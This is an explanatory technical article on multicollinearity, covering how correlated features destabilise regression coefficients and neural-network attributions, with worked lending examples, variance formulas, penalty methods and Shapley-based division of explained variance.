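# Multicollinearity and feature attribution, from regression coefficients to explanations of neural networks

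## Basic ideas of regression, attribution and correlated inputs

Multicollinearity is strong linear dependence among the features in a data set. A feature is one variable given to a model, such as an applicant's income, one time step of a series or one word of a text. Feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to a model's predictions, which makes sense only if the features' contributions can be separated. When two features nearly always move together, the data allow a good estimate of their joint effect but only a poor estimate of each feature's share. Statisticians have long known this problem from regression coefficients, and it also arises when researchers try to explain the predictions of neural networks.

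### Linear regression and the meaning of a coefficient

Linear regression predicts a target as a constant plus a weighted sum of features:

prediction = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Statisticians call the features regressors or predictors, and the weights coefficients. The usual fitting method, least squares, finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. Each coefficient has a conditional meaning. For example, b₁ is the change in the prediction when x₁ rises by one unit and every other regressor stays fixed.

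The condition can change a coefficient a lot. Penn State's *Multicollinearity & Other Regression Pitfalls*, a chapter of an online statistics course, illustrates this with measurements from 20 people with high blood pressure. With body surface area as the only regressor, its coefficient is 34.4 mm Hg per square metre. Adding weight to the model lowers it to 5.83. Both coefficients are correct. People with more body surface also weigh more, so the first coefficient reflects both differences, while the second is the difference per square metre between people of the same weight. The predictions hardly change. For a person of 92 kg and 2 square metres, the model with weight alone predicts 112.7 mm Hg, the one with body surface area alone predicts 114.1, and the one with both predicts 112.8.

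Correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Weight and body surface area have a correlation of 0.875 in these data. Multicollinearity includes high correlation between two features, but also cases where one feature is nearly a weighted sum of several others. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago give an example where the sum is exact, X₃ = X₁ + X₂. An analyst can remove X₃ from the formula, add its coefficient to those of X₁ and X₂, and get identical fitted values, so nobody could choose between the two versions from such data, however much they had.

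Analysts sometimes create multicollinearity themselves, for example by including both x and x² in a model. More often it arises in observational data, where researchers record values as they occur and cannot vary one feature while holding correlated features fixed.

### Near-copies and missing cases

Suppose a lender records each applicant's loan amount and monthly repayment. If most loans run for the same term at similar interest rates, the repayment is almost a fixed fraction of the loan, and a plot of the two shows applicants along a narrow diagonal band. Two corners of the plot are nearly empty because hardly anyone has a large loan with a small repayment, or a small loan with a large repayment. Yet in a regression on both inputs, the coefficient on loan amount describes a change to a larger loan at the same repayment, which is a step towards one of those corners.

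Penn State compares fitting a plane to data like these to sitting on a chair with two legs. The data support the plane firmly along the diagonal but barely to either side, so its sideways tilt can change from one sample to the next. That tilt determines how the effect is divided between the two coefficients. The variance inflation factor measures how much the correlation increases each coefficient's uncertainty.

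A made-up example shows how much room this leaves. Put loan amount and repayment on a common scale where zero is the average applicant, and suppose that the two are almost equal for everyone in the records. Four formulas for a risk score then look like this:

| Formula | Score when loan = 1 and repayment = 1 | Score when loan = 1 and repayment = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × loan | 2 | 2 |
| 2 × repayment | 2 | −2 |
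| loan + repayment | 2 | 0 |
| 3 × loan − repayment | 2 | 4 |

The formulas give the same result for a typical applicant but very different results for someone with a large loan and a small repayment, a combination that does not appear in the records.

### Attribution methods

A neural network has no single coefficient for each feature. It passes the features through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, so the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. Attribution methods supply a substitute for the coefficient.

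Local attribution concerns one prediction, such as the refusal of one applicant. Global attribution concerns a model's predictions overall, for instance which features matter most across all applicants. Analysts often build a global score by averaging the absolute values of local scores. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) list the mean absolute SHAP value as one such score in *The Attribution Impossibility*. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature that is important globally may be unimportant in a particular case, and vice versa.

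Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature at a given input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied it to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoning that a network is roughly linear near any one image, with the derivatives as its weights. A large derivative means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot.

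Input times gradient multiplies the derivative of the output with respect to each feature by that feature's value. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the feature were set to zero.

The gradient at a single point can miss a feature's contribution. If the output rises as a feature increases and then levels off, the gradient on the plateau is zero, even though the feature raised the output to that level. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addresses this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. Multiplying each feature's average gradient by its difference from the baseline gives attributions that add up to the difference between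 the outputs at the input and the baseline.

Ribeiro and colleagues developed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of one input, for example by deleting words, and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and reports the coefficients. Salih (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Multicollinearity*, notes that interpreting these coefficients requires the usual assumption that all other features stay constant, which is unrealistic when the features are collinear.

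Permutation importance is a global method that Leo Breiman proposed for random forests (large collections of decision trees). The analyst shuffles the values of one feature across the data set, leaves the other features unchanged, and measures how much the model's error grows. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express the result as a ratio, so a value of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the error, and 1 means that the error does not change.

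*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts with the average prediction and adds the features one at a time until it reaches the actual prediction. Each feature is credited with the change in the prediction when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value from game theory. The calculation needs a value function, which assigns a value to each subset of features when the rest are unknown. Marginal SHAP fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while conditional SHAP fills them in with values that are likely given the known ones. Lundberg and Lee include Shapley regression values, an older method for linear models with multicollinearity, among the techniques they unify.

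### Sequences as correlated features

Deep sequence models are neural networks for ordered data such as sensor readings or text. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a running summary, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A transformer processes many positions in parallel and uses attention to compute how strongly each position should draw on the others. Transformers underlie today's large language models.

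For attribution, every time step or word counts as a feature, so a single input can have hundreds or thousands of features, and neighbouring ones are rarely independent. Room temperature at 10:05 is close to room temperature at 10:00 because the room warms and cools slowly compared with the rate of measurement. In text, words depend on each other through grammar and subject matter. A plural subject calls for a plural verb, "New" often comes before "York", and an article that mentions a goalkeeper will probably mention a goal. Two sentences in a document may also state the same fact. Dependence between words need not be linear to cause the same difficulty, which is that one word seldom varies while everything around it stays the same.

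### Effects on the fit and effects on the explanation

Correlation can affect the fit, meaning which model training produces. If repayment is almost a copy of loan amount, all four formulas in the table predict the lender's records about equally well. Which formula training produces then depends on minor factors, such as the particular sample, the random starting weights of a network, or a penalty that favours models with few features.

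Fisher and colleagues use the name Rashomon set for the models whose expected error is at most a small margin above that of a reference model. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) adds that these models may rely on different features. An attribution method could therefore describe each model perfectly and still give conflicting descriptions across the set.

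Correlation between features can also affect the explanation of a fixed model. Most attribution methods change some features and leave others alone. When features are correlated, many of the resulting inputs could never be observed. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy status. Measuring the importance of pregnancy by permutation means evaluating this model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children and extend the objection to SHAP. The model was not trained on such cases, so its outputs for them are extrapolations.

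Methods differ in how far they stray from the data:

| Method | Scope | Inputs at which it evaluates the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | local | the actual input |
| Input times gradient | local | the actual input |
| Integrated gradients | local | points on the line from the baseline to the actual input |
| LIME | local | altered copies of the actual input |
| Permutation importance | global | real cases with one feature taken from another case |
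| SHAP | local, often averaged into a global score | mixtures of the actual input and filled-in values |

Gradient saliency needs no artificial input, but it has the same problem. A partial derivative measures how the output responds to a small change in one feature with the others held fixed, and for the lender's data such a change moves the input off the diagonal.

An analyst can separate the effect of correlated inputs on the fit from their effect on the explanation. Retraining the model and applying the same attribution method again shows the effect on the fit. Keeping the model and changing how the method fills in or alters features shows the effect on the explanation. Some methods sample randomly, so both comparisons have to allow for sampling noise. The two effects can also compound, because models that agree about every real applicant may disagree sharply about the artificial applicants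 a method constructs.

The right explanation for a fixed model depends partly on what the explanation is for. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast a refused loan applicant with a biologist. The applicant wants to know what the lender's model did, so a feature that the model ignores should receive no credit. The biologist is looking for genes that influence the response to a drug and cares little about any particular model, so it may help to spread credit over all the correlated genes carrying the signal. Chen and colleagues also observe that credit can be spread when explaining the model, as in conditional SHAP, or within the model itself, through training penalties that spread weight across correlated features.

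### Splitting, instability and misleading credit

Three symptoms recur when features are correlated, and the lender's data can produce all of them.

Splitting means dividing one shared effect among several features. Suppose a trained model uses the formula loan + repayment, plus an income term with a coefficient of size 1.5 on the same scale. Income then ranks first, although loan and repayment, with coefficients of 1 each, give debt a total effect of 2. The coefficients describe the formula correctly, but their ranking gives a poor idea of what drives the score. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) lists synonyms in text and collinear sensors as other features that can split credit this way. Salih describes a different outcome, where only one of two collinear features gets a high SHAP score. This can happen when the model relies on only one of them, but it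 isn't a general rule, since SHAP credits both loan and repayment here.

Instability means that the attributions change when the model is retrained. One training run may produce the model 2 × loan and the next 2 × repayment. These models predict equally well, but each attributes its predictions entirely to a different input. Caraker and colleagues describe the same problem in a credit model, where retraining with a different random seed can change whether annual income or the debt-to-income ratio ranks as the most important input. The reason a lender gives a refused applicant could then depend on the seed.

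Misleading credit is an attribution that suggests something false about the model or the world. In the formula 3 × loan − repayment, the negative coefficient on repayment seems to show that higher repayments make default less likely, although applicants with higher repayments are riskier. The explanation method can also cause the error. If the model is 2 × loan, conditional SHAP still gives repayment some of the credit because repayment helps predict the loan amount. An applicant who acted on this by spreading the same loan over a longer term would pay less each month but receive the same score.

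## What correlation does to regression coefficients

When two features in a regression are positively correlated, least squares estimates the sum of their coefficients more precisely than the difference.

### The variance of a coefficient

Suppose that the target follows

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

where β₁ and β₂ are the true coefficients and ε is a random error with variance σ², independent of the features and from one case to the next. An analyst has n cases and standardises both features, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 in the sample. Their correlation is r. Least squares gives estimates b₁ and b₂, which would come out somewhat differently with new random errors.

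The algebra is easiest after replacing the features with half their sum and half their difference:

s = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and d = (x₁ − x₂)/2

Any prediction in terms of x₁ and x₂ is also a prediction in terms of s and d:

b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ = (b₁ + b₂)s + (b₁ − b₂)d

The coefficient on s is therefore the sum of the original coefficients, and the coefficient on d is their difference. Because x₁ and x₂ have equal variances, s and d are uncorrelated, and least squares estimates their coefficients independently of each other. The variance of each estimate is σ² divided by n times the variance of the feature. Since s has variance (1 + r)/2 and d has variance (1 − r)/2,

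Var(b₁ + b₂) = (σ²/n) × 2/(1 + r)

Var(b₁ − b₂) = (σ²/n) × 2/(1 − r)

Each original coefficient is half the sum plus or minus half the difference, which gives

Var(b₁) = Var(b₂) = (σ²/n) × 1/(1 − r²)

Cov(b₁, b₂) = −(σ²/n) × r/(1 − r²)

When r is positive, the covariance between the two estimates is negative, so if one estimate is too high, the other tends to be too low. The factor 1/(1 − r²) is called the variance inflation factor, or VIF. Correlation multiplies the standard error by the square root of the VIF, where the standard error is the typical size of an estimate's random deviation from the true coefficient.

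| Correlation r | VIF | Standard error compared with r = 0 | Variance of the difference divided by variance of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 | 39 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 7.1 | 199 |

When two features have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each coefficient is about 3.2 times larger than it would be if the features were uncorrelated. The variance of the difference between the two estimated coefficients is 39 times the variance of their sum, which is estimated slightly more precisely as the correlation rises. In the blood-pressure data, weight and body surface area have a correlation of 0.875, which gives each a variance inflation factor (VIF) of 4.3 when they are the only two regressors.

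With more features, the VIF of feature j is 1/(1 − R²ⱼ), where R²ⱼ is the share of that feature's variance explained by a linear regression on all the others. The remaining share, 1 − R²ⱼ, is the feature's separate variation, and only this part helps to estimate its coefficient. *Collinearity* (Sundberg, 2002) notes that the VIFs are the diagonal entries of the inverse of the correlation matrix.

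### A sign flip in four observations

In this made-up example, the true risk score is loan + repayment. Both features are measured as differences from their averages, and their correlation is 0.946. Samples A and B contain applicants with the same loans and repayments but different random errors.

| Applicant | Loan | Repayment | True score | Outcome in sample A | Outcome in sample B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
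| 1 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 | −5 | −7 | −12 | −10 | −16 |
| 4 | −7 | −5 | −12 | −14 | −8 |

Least squares gives these formulas:

- Sample A: 2.5 × loan − 0.5 × repayment
- Sample B: −0.5 × loan + 2.5 × repayment

In sample A, the two applicants whose loan exceeds their repayment happen to have positive errors, and the other two have negative ones. Least squares fits this pattern using the difference between loan and repayment, because nothing else in the model could account for it. In sample B, the signs of the errors are reversed. The coefficients add up to the correct total of 2 in both samples, so both formulas predict 12 for an applicant with a loan of 6 and a repayment of 6. For a loan of 6 and a repayment of −6, the true score is 0, but the formula from sample A predicts 18 and the one from sample B predicts −18.

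Vanhove (2021), in *Collinearity isn't a disease that needs curing*, simulated 10,000 samples of 50 observations with a correlation of 0.98 between the predictors, and another 10,000 with no correlation. The true coefficients were 0.4 and 1.9, and the random error had a standard deviation of 3.5. The estimates of the smaller coefficient averaged 0.4 in both cases, but they varied much more when the predictors were correlated, and often came out negative. If each predictor has a standard deviation of 1, the variance formula gives this estimate a standard error of about 2.5 with the correlation and 0.5 without it. The estimate would then have the wrong sign in about 44% of the correlated samples and 21% of the uncorrelated ones.

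When predictors are correlated, a model can also fit well overall even though neither coefficient differs clearly from zero. In one of Vanhove's data sets with a correlation of 0.98, a test of both predictors together gave a p-value of 0.001, yet both 95% confidence intervals included zero. This can happen because the joint test checks whether the predictors together account for variation in the outcome, while each interval concerns what one predictor adds when the other is already in the model. If the two are nearly identical, each adds little. Dividing the variance they jointly explain between them requires another rule, such as the Shapley value.

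An unexpected sign can reflect a real relationship rather than sampling error, because each coefficient is conditional on the other regressors. In an example from Vanhove, older children do better than younger ones on a foreign-language writing task, but worse than younger children with the same previous exposure to the language, motivation and vocabulary. A larger sample helps tell the two cases apart, since a sign due to random error will tend to disappear and a real conditional difference will remain.

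### Exact copies

When r = 1, the difference d is zero for every case and the formula for the variance of its coefficient divides by zero. All pairs of coefficients with the same sum give identical predictions, so least squares has infinitely many solutions. The sum b₁ + b₂ still has a unique estimate.

Collinearity among some features need not inflate the variances of the other features' coefficients. Belsley and Klema (1974), in *Detecting and Assessing the Problems Caused by Multicollinearity*, analysed a data matrix with five columns. The fifth is exactly twice the fourth, and both are orthogonal to the first three, which for centred data means uncorrelated. The variances of the first three coefficients were all below 0.01 times the error variance, while the computed variances of the last two were more than 10²³ times the error variance. Those two variances are undefined in exact arithmetic,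 and the computed values were finite only because of rounding.

### How penalties choose among equivalent fits

Analysts often deal with collinear features by adding a penalty on the size of the coefficients to the sum of squared errors. Ridge regression adds λ(b₁² + b₂²), where the number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The lasso adds λ(|b₁| + |b₂|), and the elastic net adds a penalty of each kind. If repayment is an exact copy of loan, the four formulas from the earlier lending example fit equally well, and only the penalty distinguishes them:

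| Formula | Sum of squares (ridge) | Sum of absolute values (lasso) | Both added (elastic net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × loan | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 × repayment | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| loan + repayment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 × loan − repayment | 10 | 4 | 14 |

Ridge selects the equal split. The reason is the identity

b₁² + b₂² = ½(b₁ + b₂)² + ½(b₁ − b₂)²

With exact copies, the fit depends only on the sum of their coefficients, so ridge can reduce the second term to zero without reducing accuracy. Ridge gives the copies equal coefficients only when they are on the same scale. If repayment were exactly ten times loan, ridge would give repayment a coefficient ten times as large as loan's, which is one reason analysts standardise features first.

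The lasso penalty rules out 3 × loan − repayment, but it is the same for every split in which neither coefficient is negative, so the choice among those splits depends on the software. For example, an algorithm that starts from zero and updates one coefficient at a time puts all the weight on whichever copy it updates first. The elastic net adds a squared term, which selects the split with equal coefficients.

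Near-copies are more common than exact copies. For two standardised features with correlation r, ridge multiplies the sum of their least-squares coefficients by (1 + r)/(1 + r + λ/n) and the difference by (1 − r)/(1 − r + λ/n). With r = 0.95 and λ/n = 0.05, it keeps 97.5% of the sum but only half of the difference. Ridge therefore shrinks most where the data provide the least information.

The lasso, by contrast, tends to keep only one of two near-copies. When both coefficients are positive, its penalty depends only on their sum, so it leaves the noisy least-squares estimate of their difference unchanged. But with near-copies, the estimated difference is often larger than the sum, which makes one coefficient negative. A negative coefficient offset by a larger positive one adds a lot to the penalty and improves the fit very little, so a moderate penalty sets the negative coefficient to exactly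 zero.

Applied to the four-applicant samples with a penalty weight of 8 on each term, the methods give these coefficients for loan and repayment:

| Method | Sample A | Sample B | Sum in each sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2.50 and −0.50 | −0.50 and 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Ridge | 1.72 and 0.22 | 0.22 and 1.72 | 1.95 |
| Lasso | 2.00 and 0 | 0 and 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Elastic net | 1.71 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 1.71 | 1.92 |

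Both true coefficients are 1. An analyst who used the lasso would conclude from sample A that only the loan matters and from sample B that only the repayment does. Ridge and the elastic net keep both features and halve the gap between their coefficients, although the ranking still reverses between samples. In *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, Zou and Hastie (2005) call this tendency of strongly correlated predictors to enter or leave the model together a grouping effect. The elastic net often outperformed the lasso in their simulations and on real data.

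A penalty makes the coefficients more stable by adding an assumption. When Vanhove applied ridge regression to the simulated data with a correlation of 0.98, it pulled the estimates of the weaker coefficient up, away from zero, and those of the stronger one down. Ridge moves the two towards each other whether or not the true coefficients are equal. Belsley and Klema, who objected to ridge on similar grounds, proved that if the features are exactly collinear, ridge coefficients satisfy the same linear equation in every sample. For two copies of a feature on the same scale, that equation is b₁ = b₂, so the equal coefficients come from the penalty and are not evidence that the two features matter equally.

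Changing the set of features changes what a coefficient measures, as in the blood-pressure data. If the analyst drops x₂, the coefficient on x₁ estimates β₁ + rβ₂ instead of β₁. With Vanhove's values and predictors on the same scale, that is 0.4 + 0.98 × 1.9, or about 2.3. Some analysts replace x₂ with its residual, the part that x₁ does not predict. Vanhove shows that this leaves the coefficient on x₂ as variable as before. It also assigns all the shared variation to x₁, whose coefficient again becomes about 2.3.

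### The econometric debate

Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether collinearity makes a regression meaningless or only imprecise. In *Statistical Confluence Analysis by Means of Complete Regression Systems*, Frisch (1934) argued that it makes the regression meaningless. Frisch considered three variables that obey two exact linear relations. All the observations then lie on a line, and a line does not determine a plane, so the regression coefficients take the form 0/0. With errors of observation, each coefficient becomes one error divided by another, which looks like an ordinary estimate. Frisch called this "fictitious determinateness" and thought standard errors were no safeguard, since they suffer from the same problem. Frisch believed that a substantial part of recent regression work on economic data was nonsense for this reason, but exempted controlled experiments.

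Frisch's early criterion for multicollinearity was the determinant of the correlation matrix, which equals 1 − r² for two variables and falls to zero as they become collinear. In *Multicollinearity in regression analysis; the problem revisited* (working paper 1964, journal article 1967), Farrar and Glauber built a formal test on the same determinant. Their procedure first tests whether the features, taken together, are uncorrelated. It then regresses each feature on the rest to find which ones are affected, and finally examines partial correlations to find which features are related to each other.

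Belsley and Klema thought this was the wrong test. The standard regression model treats the features as given, so a hypothesis about the population they came from is irrelevant. The test can also give a significant result when every coefficient is well estimated. For two features, the first-stage statistic is −(n − 2.5) × ln(1 − r²), and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. With 200 cases and a correlation of 0.3, the statistic is 18.6, although the correlation raises the standard errors by only 5%.

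Pairwise correlations can also miss serious collinearity, as Belsley and Klema pointed out. If a data set contains ten independent features with equal variances, plus their sum, the eleven columns are exactly collinear, but no two of them have a correlation above 0.32.

Belsley and Klema proposed splitting each coefficient's variance into parts, one for each independent direction in which the data vary. For two standardised features the directions are s and d:

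Var(b₁) = (σ²/n) × ½ × [1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 − r)]

At r = 0.95, the second term accounts for 97.5% of the variance of both coefficients. When a direction with little variation accounts for most of the variance of two or more coefficients, it indicates a harmful dependency among the corresponding features. Belsley, Edwin Kuh and Roy Welsch developed this method in their 1980 book *Regression Diagnostics*. They measured the severity of a dependency by the condition number, which is the square root of the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the scaled data's cross-product matrix. For two standardised features, it is √((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

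Rules of thumb for the VIF and the condition number do not agree. A correlation of 0.95 gives a VIF just above 10, a common threshold for concern. But it gives a condition number of only 6.2, and Belsley, Kuh and Welsch expected even weak effects to begin at about 10. Whether the correlation does any practical harm also depends on n and σ², which neither measure includes.

In a 1991 textbook, Arthur Goldberger parodied the usual chapter on multicollinearity step by step, in a passage that Giles (2011) reproduces. He suggested that textbooks cover small samples so little because the problem lacks an impressive name, and proposed "micronumerosity". The parody defines "exact micronumerosity" as a sample size of zero, and its tests for the problem involve counting on one's fingers. In the "near" version, estimates are imprecise and shift when a few observations are added, and investigators may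 wrongly accept that an effect is zero.

Correlation between features raises a coefficient's variance just as a smaller sample does. The variance of a sample mean is σ²/n, and the variance of a coefficient on one of two correlated features is σ²/(n(1 − r²)). With a correlation of 0.95, 100 cases therefore estimate one coefficient only as precisely as about 10 cases with uncorrelated features. *A Perspective on Multicollinearity*, a methodological paper, concludes that a larger sample or a model that explains more of the outcome can compensate for any degree of multicollinearity. Exact copies are an exception, because 1 − r² is then zero at any sample size.

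Belsley and Klema agreed with Goldberger that separating the effects of collinear features requires new information, such as estimates from another data set or a Bayesian prior, which specifies beforehand which coefficient values are plausible. Vanhove adds that the word "inflation" misleads people into thinking the standard errors are too large, when they correctly reflect what the sample can and cannot determine.

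Goldberger's argument is right for the standard model, in which the features are measured exactly and the error is unrelated to them. Frisch was worried about data that violate those conditions. If x₁ and x₂ are two imperfect measurements of one quantity, the difference between them is entirely measurement error. A larger sample then gives a more precise estimate of the coefficient on that difference, but this coefficient is of no interest.

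Winship and Western (2016) point out that when a model is misspecified and its features are nearly collinear, a small correlation between the features and the error can change the estimates a lot. Suppose that x₁ has a covariance of 0.05 with the error and x₂ has none. With uncorrelated features, b₁ is off by 0.05 on average. With r = 0.95, b₁ is too high by 0.51 and b₂ too low by 0.49. A larger sample does not remove these biases, and the standard errors do not reflect them. *Multicollinearity* (2018) identifies 64 articles in the *Strategic Management Journal* that report large, highly significant coefficients of opposite sign on correlated variables. It shows that such results may be false positives if an unobserved common factor drives both variables.

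### What remains reliable

When the standard assumptions hold, collinearity does not bias the coefficient estimates. Vanhove also notes that confidence intervals widen just enough that 95% intervals still contain the true coefficient 95% of the time.

Predictions remain good for cases that follow the old pattern. For a case with given values of s and d, the sampling variance of the prediction is

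(σ²/n) × [2s²/(1 + r) + 2d²/(1 − r)]

The second term has a large multiplier when r is high, but d is then small for nearly every case. Averaged over the sample, each term equals σ²/n, so the total is 2σ²/n whatever the correlation. If the two features were uncorrelated in new cases, a model fitted at r = 0.95 would have an average prediction variance of 20.5σ²/n, about ten times as large.

Sundberg illustrates this with chemical compounds that occur in nature in roughly fixed proportions. This makes it hard to tell from natural samples which compound is toxic, but a model can still predict a new sample's toxicity if the proportions are about the same. Sundberg still advises against ordinary least squares for such predictions because ridge regression and similar methods do better. Half of the average prediction variance comes from estimating the coefficient on d, even though d contributes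 little to most predictions. Shrinking that coefficient removes much of the noise.

### Five predictions for other models

If correlated inputs affect other models as they affect linear regression, attributions should show the same pattern when an analyst refits a model. The predictions below concern only how attributions differ between fits, not the explanation of a fixed model.

1. The total attribution of a group of correlated features should be stable, while the shares within the group are not. Between samples A and B, the least-squares coefficient on loan changed from 2.5 to −0.5, but the sum stayed at 2.

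2. Instability should grow with correlation, slowly at first and then steeply. In regression the VIF is only 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 but about 50 at 0.99. Other models need not follow this formula, but two features of unequal importance should swap rank more often as their correlation rises.

3. Instability should shrink as the sample grows. In regression, four times as many cases halve the standard errors, unless the features are exact copies. This concerns variation due to the sample. Least squares has no counterpart to the random starting weights of a neural network, so the formula does not say whether more data would reduce the differences they cause.

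4. Predictive accuracy should not reveal the problem. Models with very different attributions should have similar errors on test cases from the same population, because such cases rarely separate the correlated features. Their errors should diverge on cases that break the correlation.

5. Grouping correlated features should repair the instability. An analyst can average the features before fitting or add up their attributions afterwards, and must keep the signs when adding. For an applicant with a loan of 6 and a repayment of 6, the formula from sample A gives contributions of 15 and −3. These add up to the correct 12, but their absolute values add up to 18. Grouping gives a stable figure for debt as a whole but does not determine how much of it belongs to the loan and how much to the repayment.

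## Dividing explained variance among correlated regressors

Correlation among features makes individual coefficients unstable but hardly affects a regression's predictions. Many analysts therefore measure importance by dividing up R², the share of the target's variance that the regression explains. When features are uncorrelated, each one's share is the R² of a regression on that feature alone, and these shares add up to the R² of the full model. Correlated features overlap in what they explain, so the analyst needs a rule for dividing the overlap.

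Not every rule gives sensible shares. In 1960, Hoffman proposed multiplying each standardised coefficient by the feature's correlation with the target. The products add up to R², but some can be negative. In sample A of the four-applicant example, the products are 1.22 for loan and −0.22 for repayment.

### Averaging over orders

The LMG method, which Lindeman, Merenda and Gold described in a 1980 textbook, divides R² among the features without giving any of them a negative share. The analyst adds the features to the regression one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much R² rises at each step. A feature's share is the average rise when it is added.

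Suppose that y = x₁ + x₂ with no random error, and that both features have variance 1 and a correlation of r = 0.9. Either feature alone gives an R² of (1 + r)/2 = 0.95, and both together give 1. The feature entered first therefore adds 0.95 to R², and the other adds 0.05. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a share of 0.50.

Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021) draw this as two overlapping circles in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*. Here, only x₁ can explain 0.05 of the variance, only x₂ can explain another 0.05, and either feature could explain the 0.90 in the overlap. LMG gives each feature half of the overlap.

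### The Shapley value

LMG is an application of the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are features, and the value v(S) of a set of features S is the R² of a regression on that set. With d features, the share of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. SHAP uses the same formula for single predictions, with a different value function.

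Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions, or axioms. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, call them "very compelling". For R² they amount to the following:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the R² of the full model.
- Symmetry: two features have equal shares if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither.
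- Dummy: a feature has a share of zero if it adds nothing to any set.
- Additivity: if the value function is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares under those two.

Researchers arrived at the method independently several times. According to Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, Chevan and Sutherland published it in 1991 as hierarchical partitioning, and Stufken pointed out a year later that it was the Shapley value. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, derived it from game theory and offered it as a solution to multicollinearity. They said that multicollinearity biases coefficients, although under the standard assumptions it only makes them imprecise. Analysts now often call the method Shapley value regression.

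Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, note that much of the literature on variable importance uses Shapley values, though not always explicitly. The main practical obstacle is computation, because the formula requires a regression for every subset of regressors. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, mentions that marketing models often have 30 regressors, which would mean about a billion regressions.

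### Shares for unused and equivalent features

Owen and Prieur study a version called Shapley effects, in which v(S) is the variance that the best possible prediction from S, linear or not, explains. For linear functions of normally distributed features, this version agrees with LMG.

Suppose the output is x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of r with x₁ but does not appear in the formula. x₂ explains r² of the variance when it enters first and adds nothing when it enters second. Averaging over the two orders gives it a share of r²/2, which is 0.405 at r = 0.9, and x₁ has the remaining 0.595. A nonzero share for x₂ does not violate the dummy axiom, which covers only features that add nothing to any set. A feature with a coefficient of zero adds nothing to the full set of other features, but it may still add something to a smaller set.

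Owen and Prieur also prove that two features have equal Shapley effects if each determines the other exactly. Their example is the function 10⁶x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is always 10⁶ times x₂. The two features get equal shares even though x₁ has a coefficient and a scale a million times larger. Owen and Prieur consider this reasonable because the output can be computed from either feature alone.

LMG has this property only when the relation between the two features is linear. If x₁ is normally distributed, x₂ is its cube and the output is x₁, the Shapley effects are 0.50 each. A linear regression on x₂ alone explains only 60% of the output's variance, so the LMG share of x₂ is 0.30.

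### Adding a copy of a feature

Take the example y = x₁ + x₂ with r = 0.9 again, and add a third column that is an exact copy of x₁. There are now six orders:

| Order of entry | Gain from x₁ | Gain from x₂ | Gain from the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, copy | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| x₁, copy, x₂ | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| x₂, x₁, copy | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| x₂, copy, x₁ | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| copy, x₁, x₂ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
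| copy, x₂, x₁ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.35 | 0.325 |

The share of x₂ has fallen from 0.50 to 0.35, although x₂, y and the relation between them have not changed. It fell because the feature that enters first gains 0.95, and x₂ now enters first in a third of the orders instead of half. The two identical columns together have a share of 0.65.

With k identical columns in total, the share of x₂ is

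(1 − r)/2 + r/(k + 1)

At r = 0.9 and k = 10, x₂'s share is 0.13. As k grows, the share approaches 0.05, the amount x₂ adds when all the other columns are already in the model. Near-copies have almost the same effect as exact copies, because LMG shares change continuously with the correlations.

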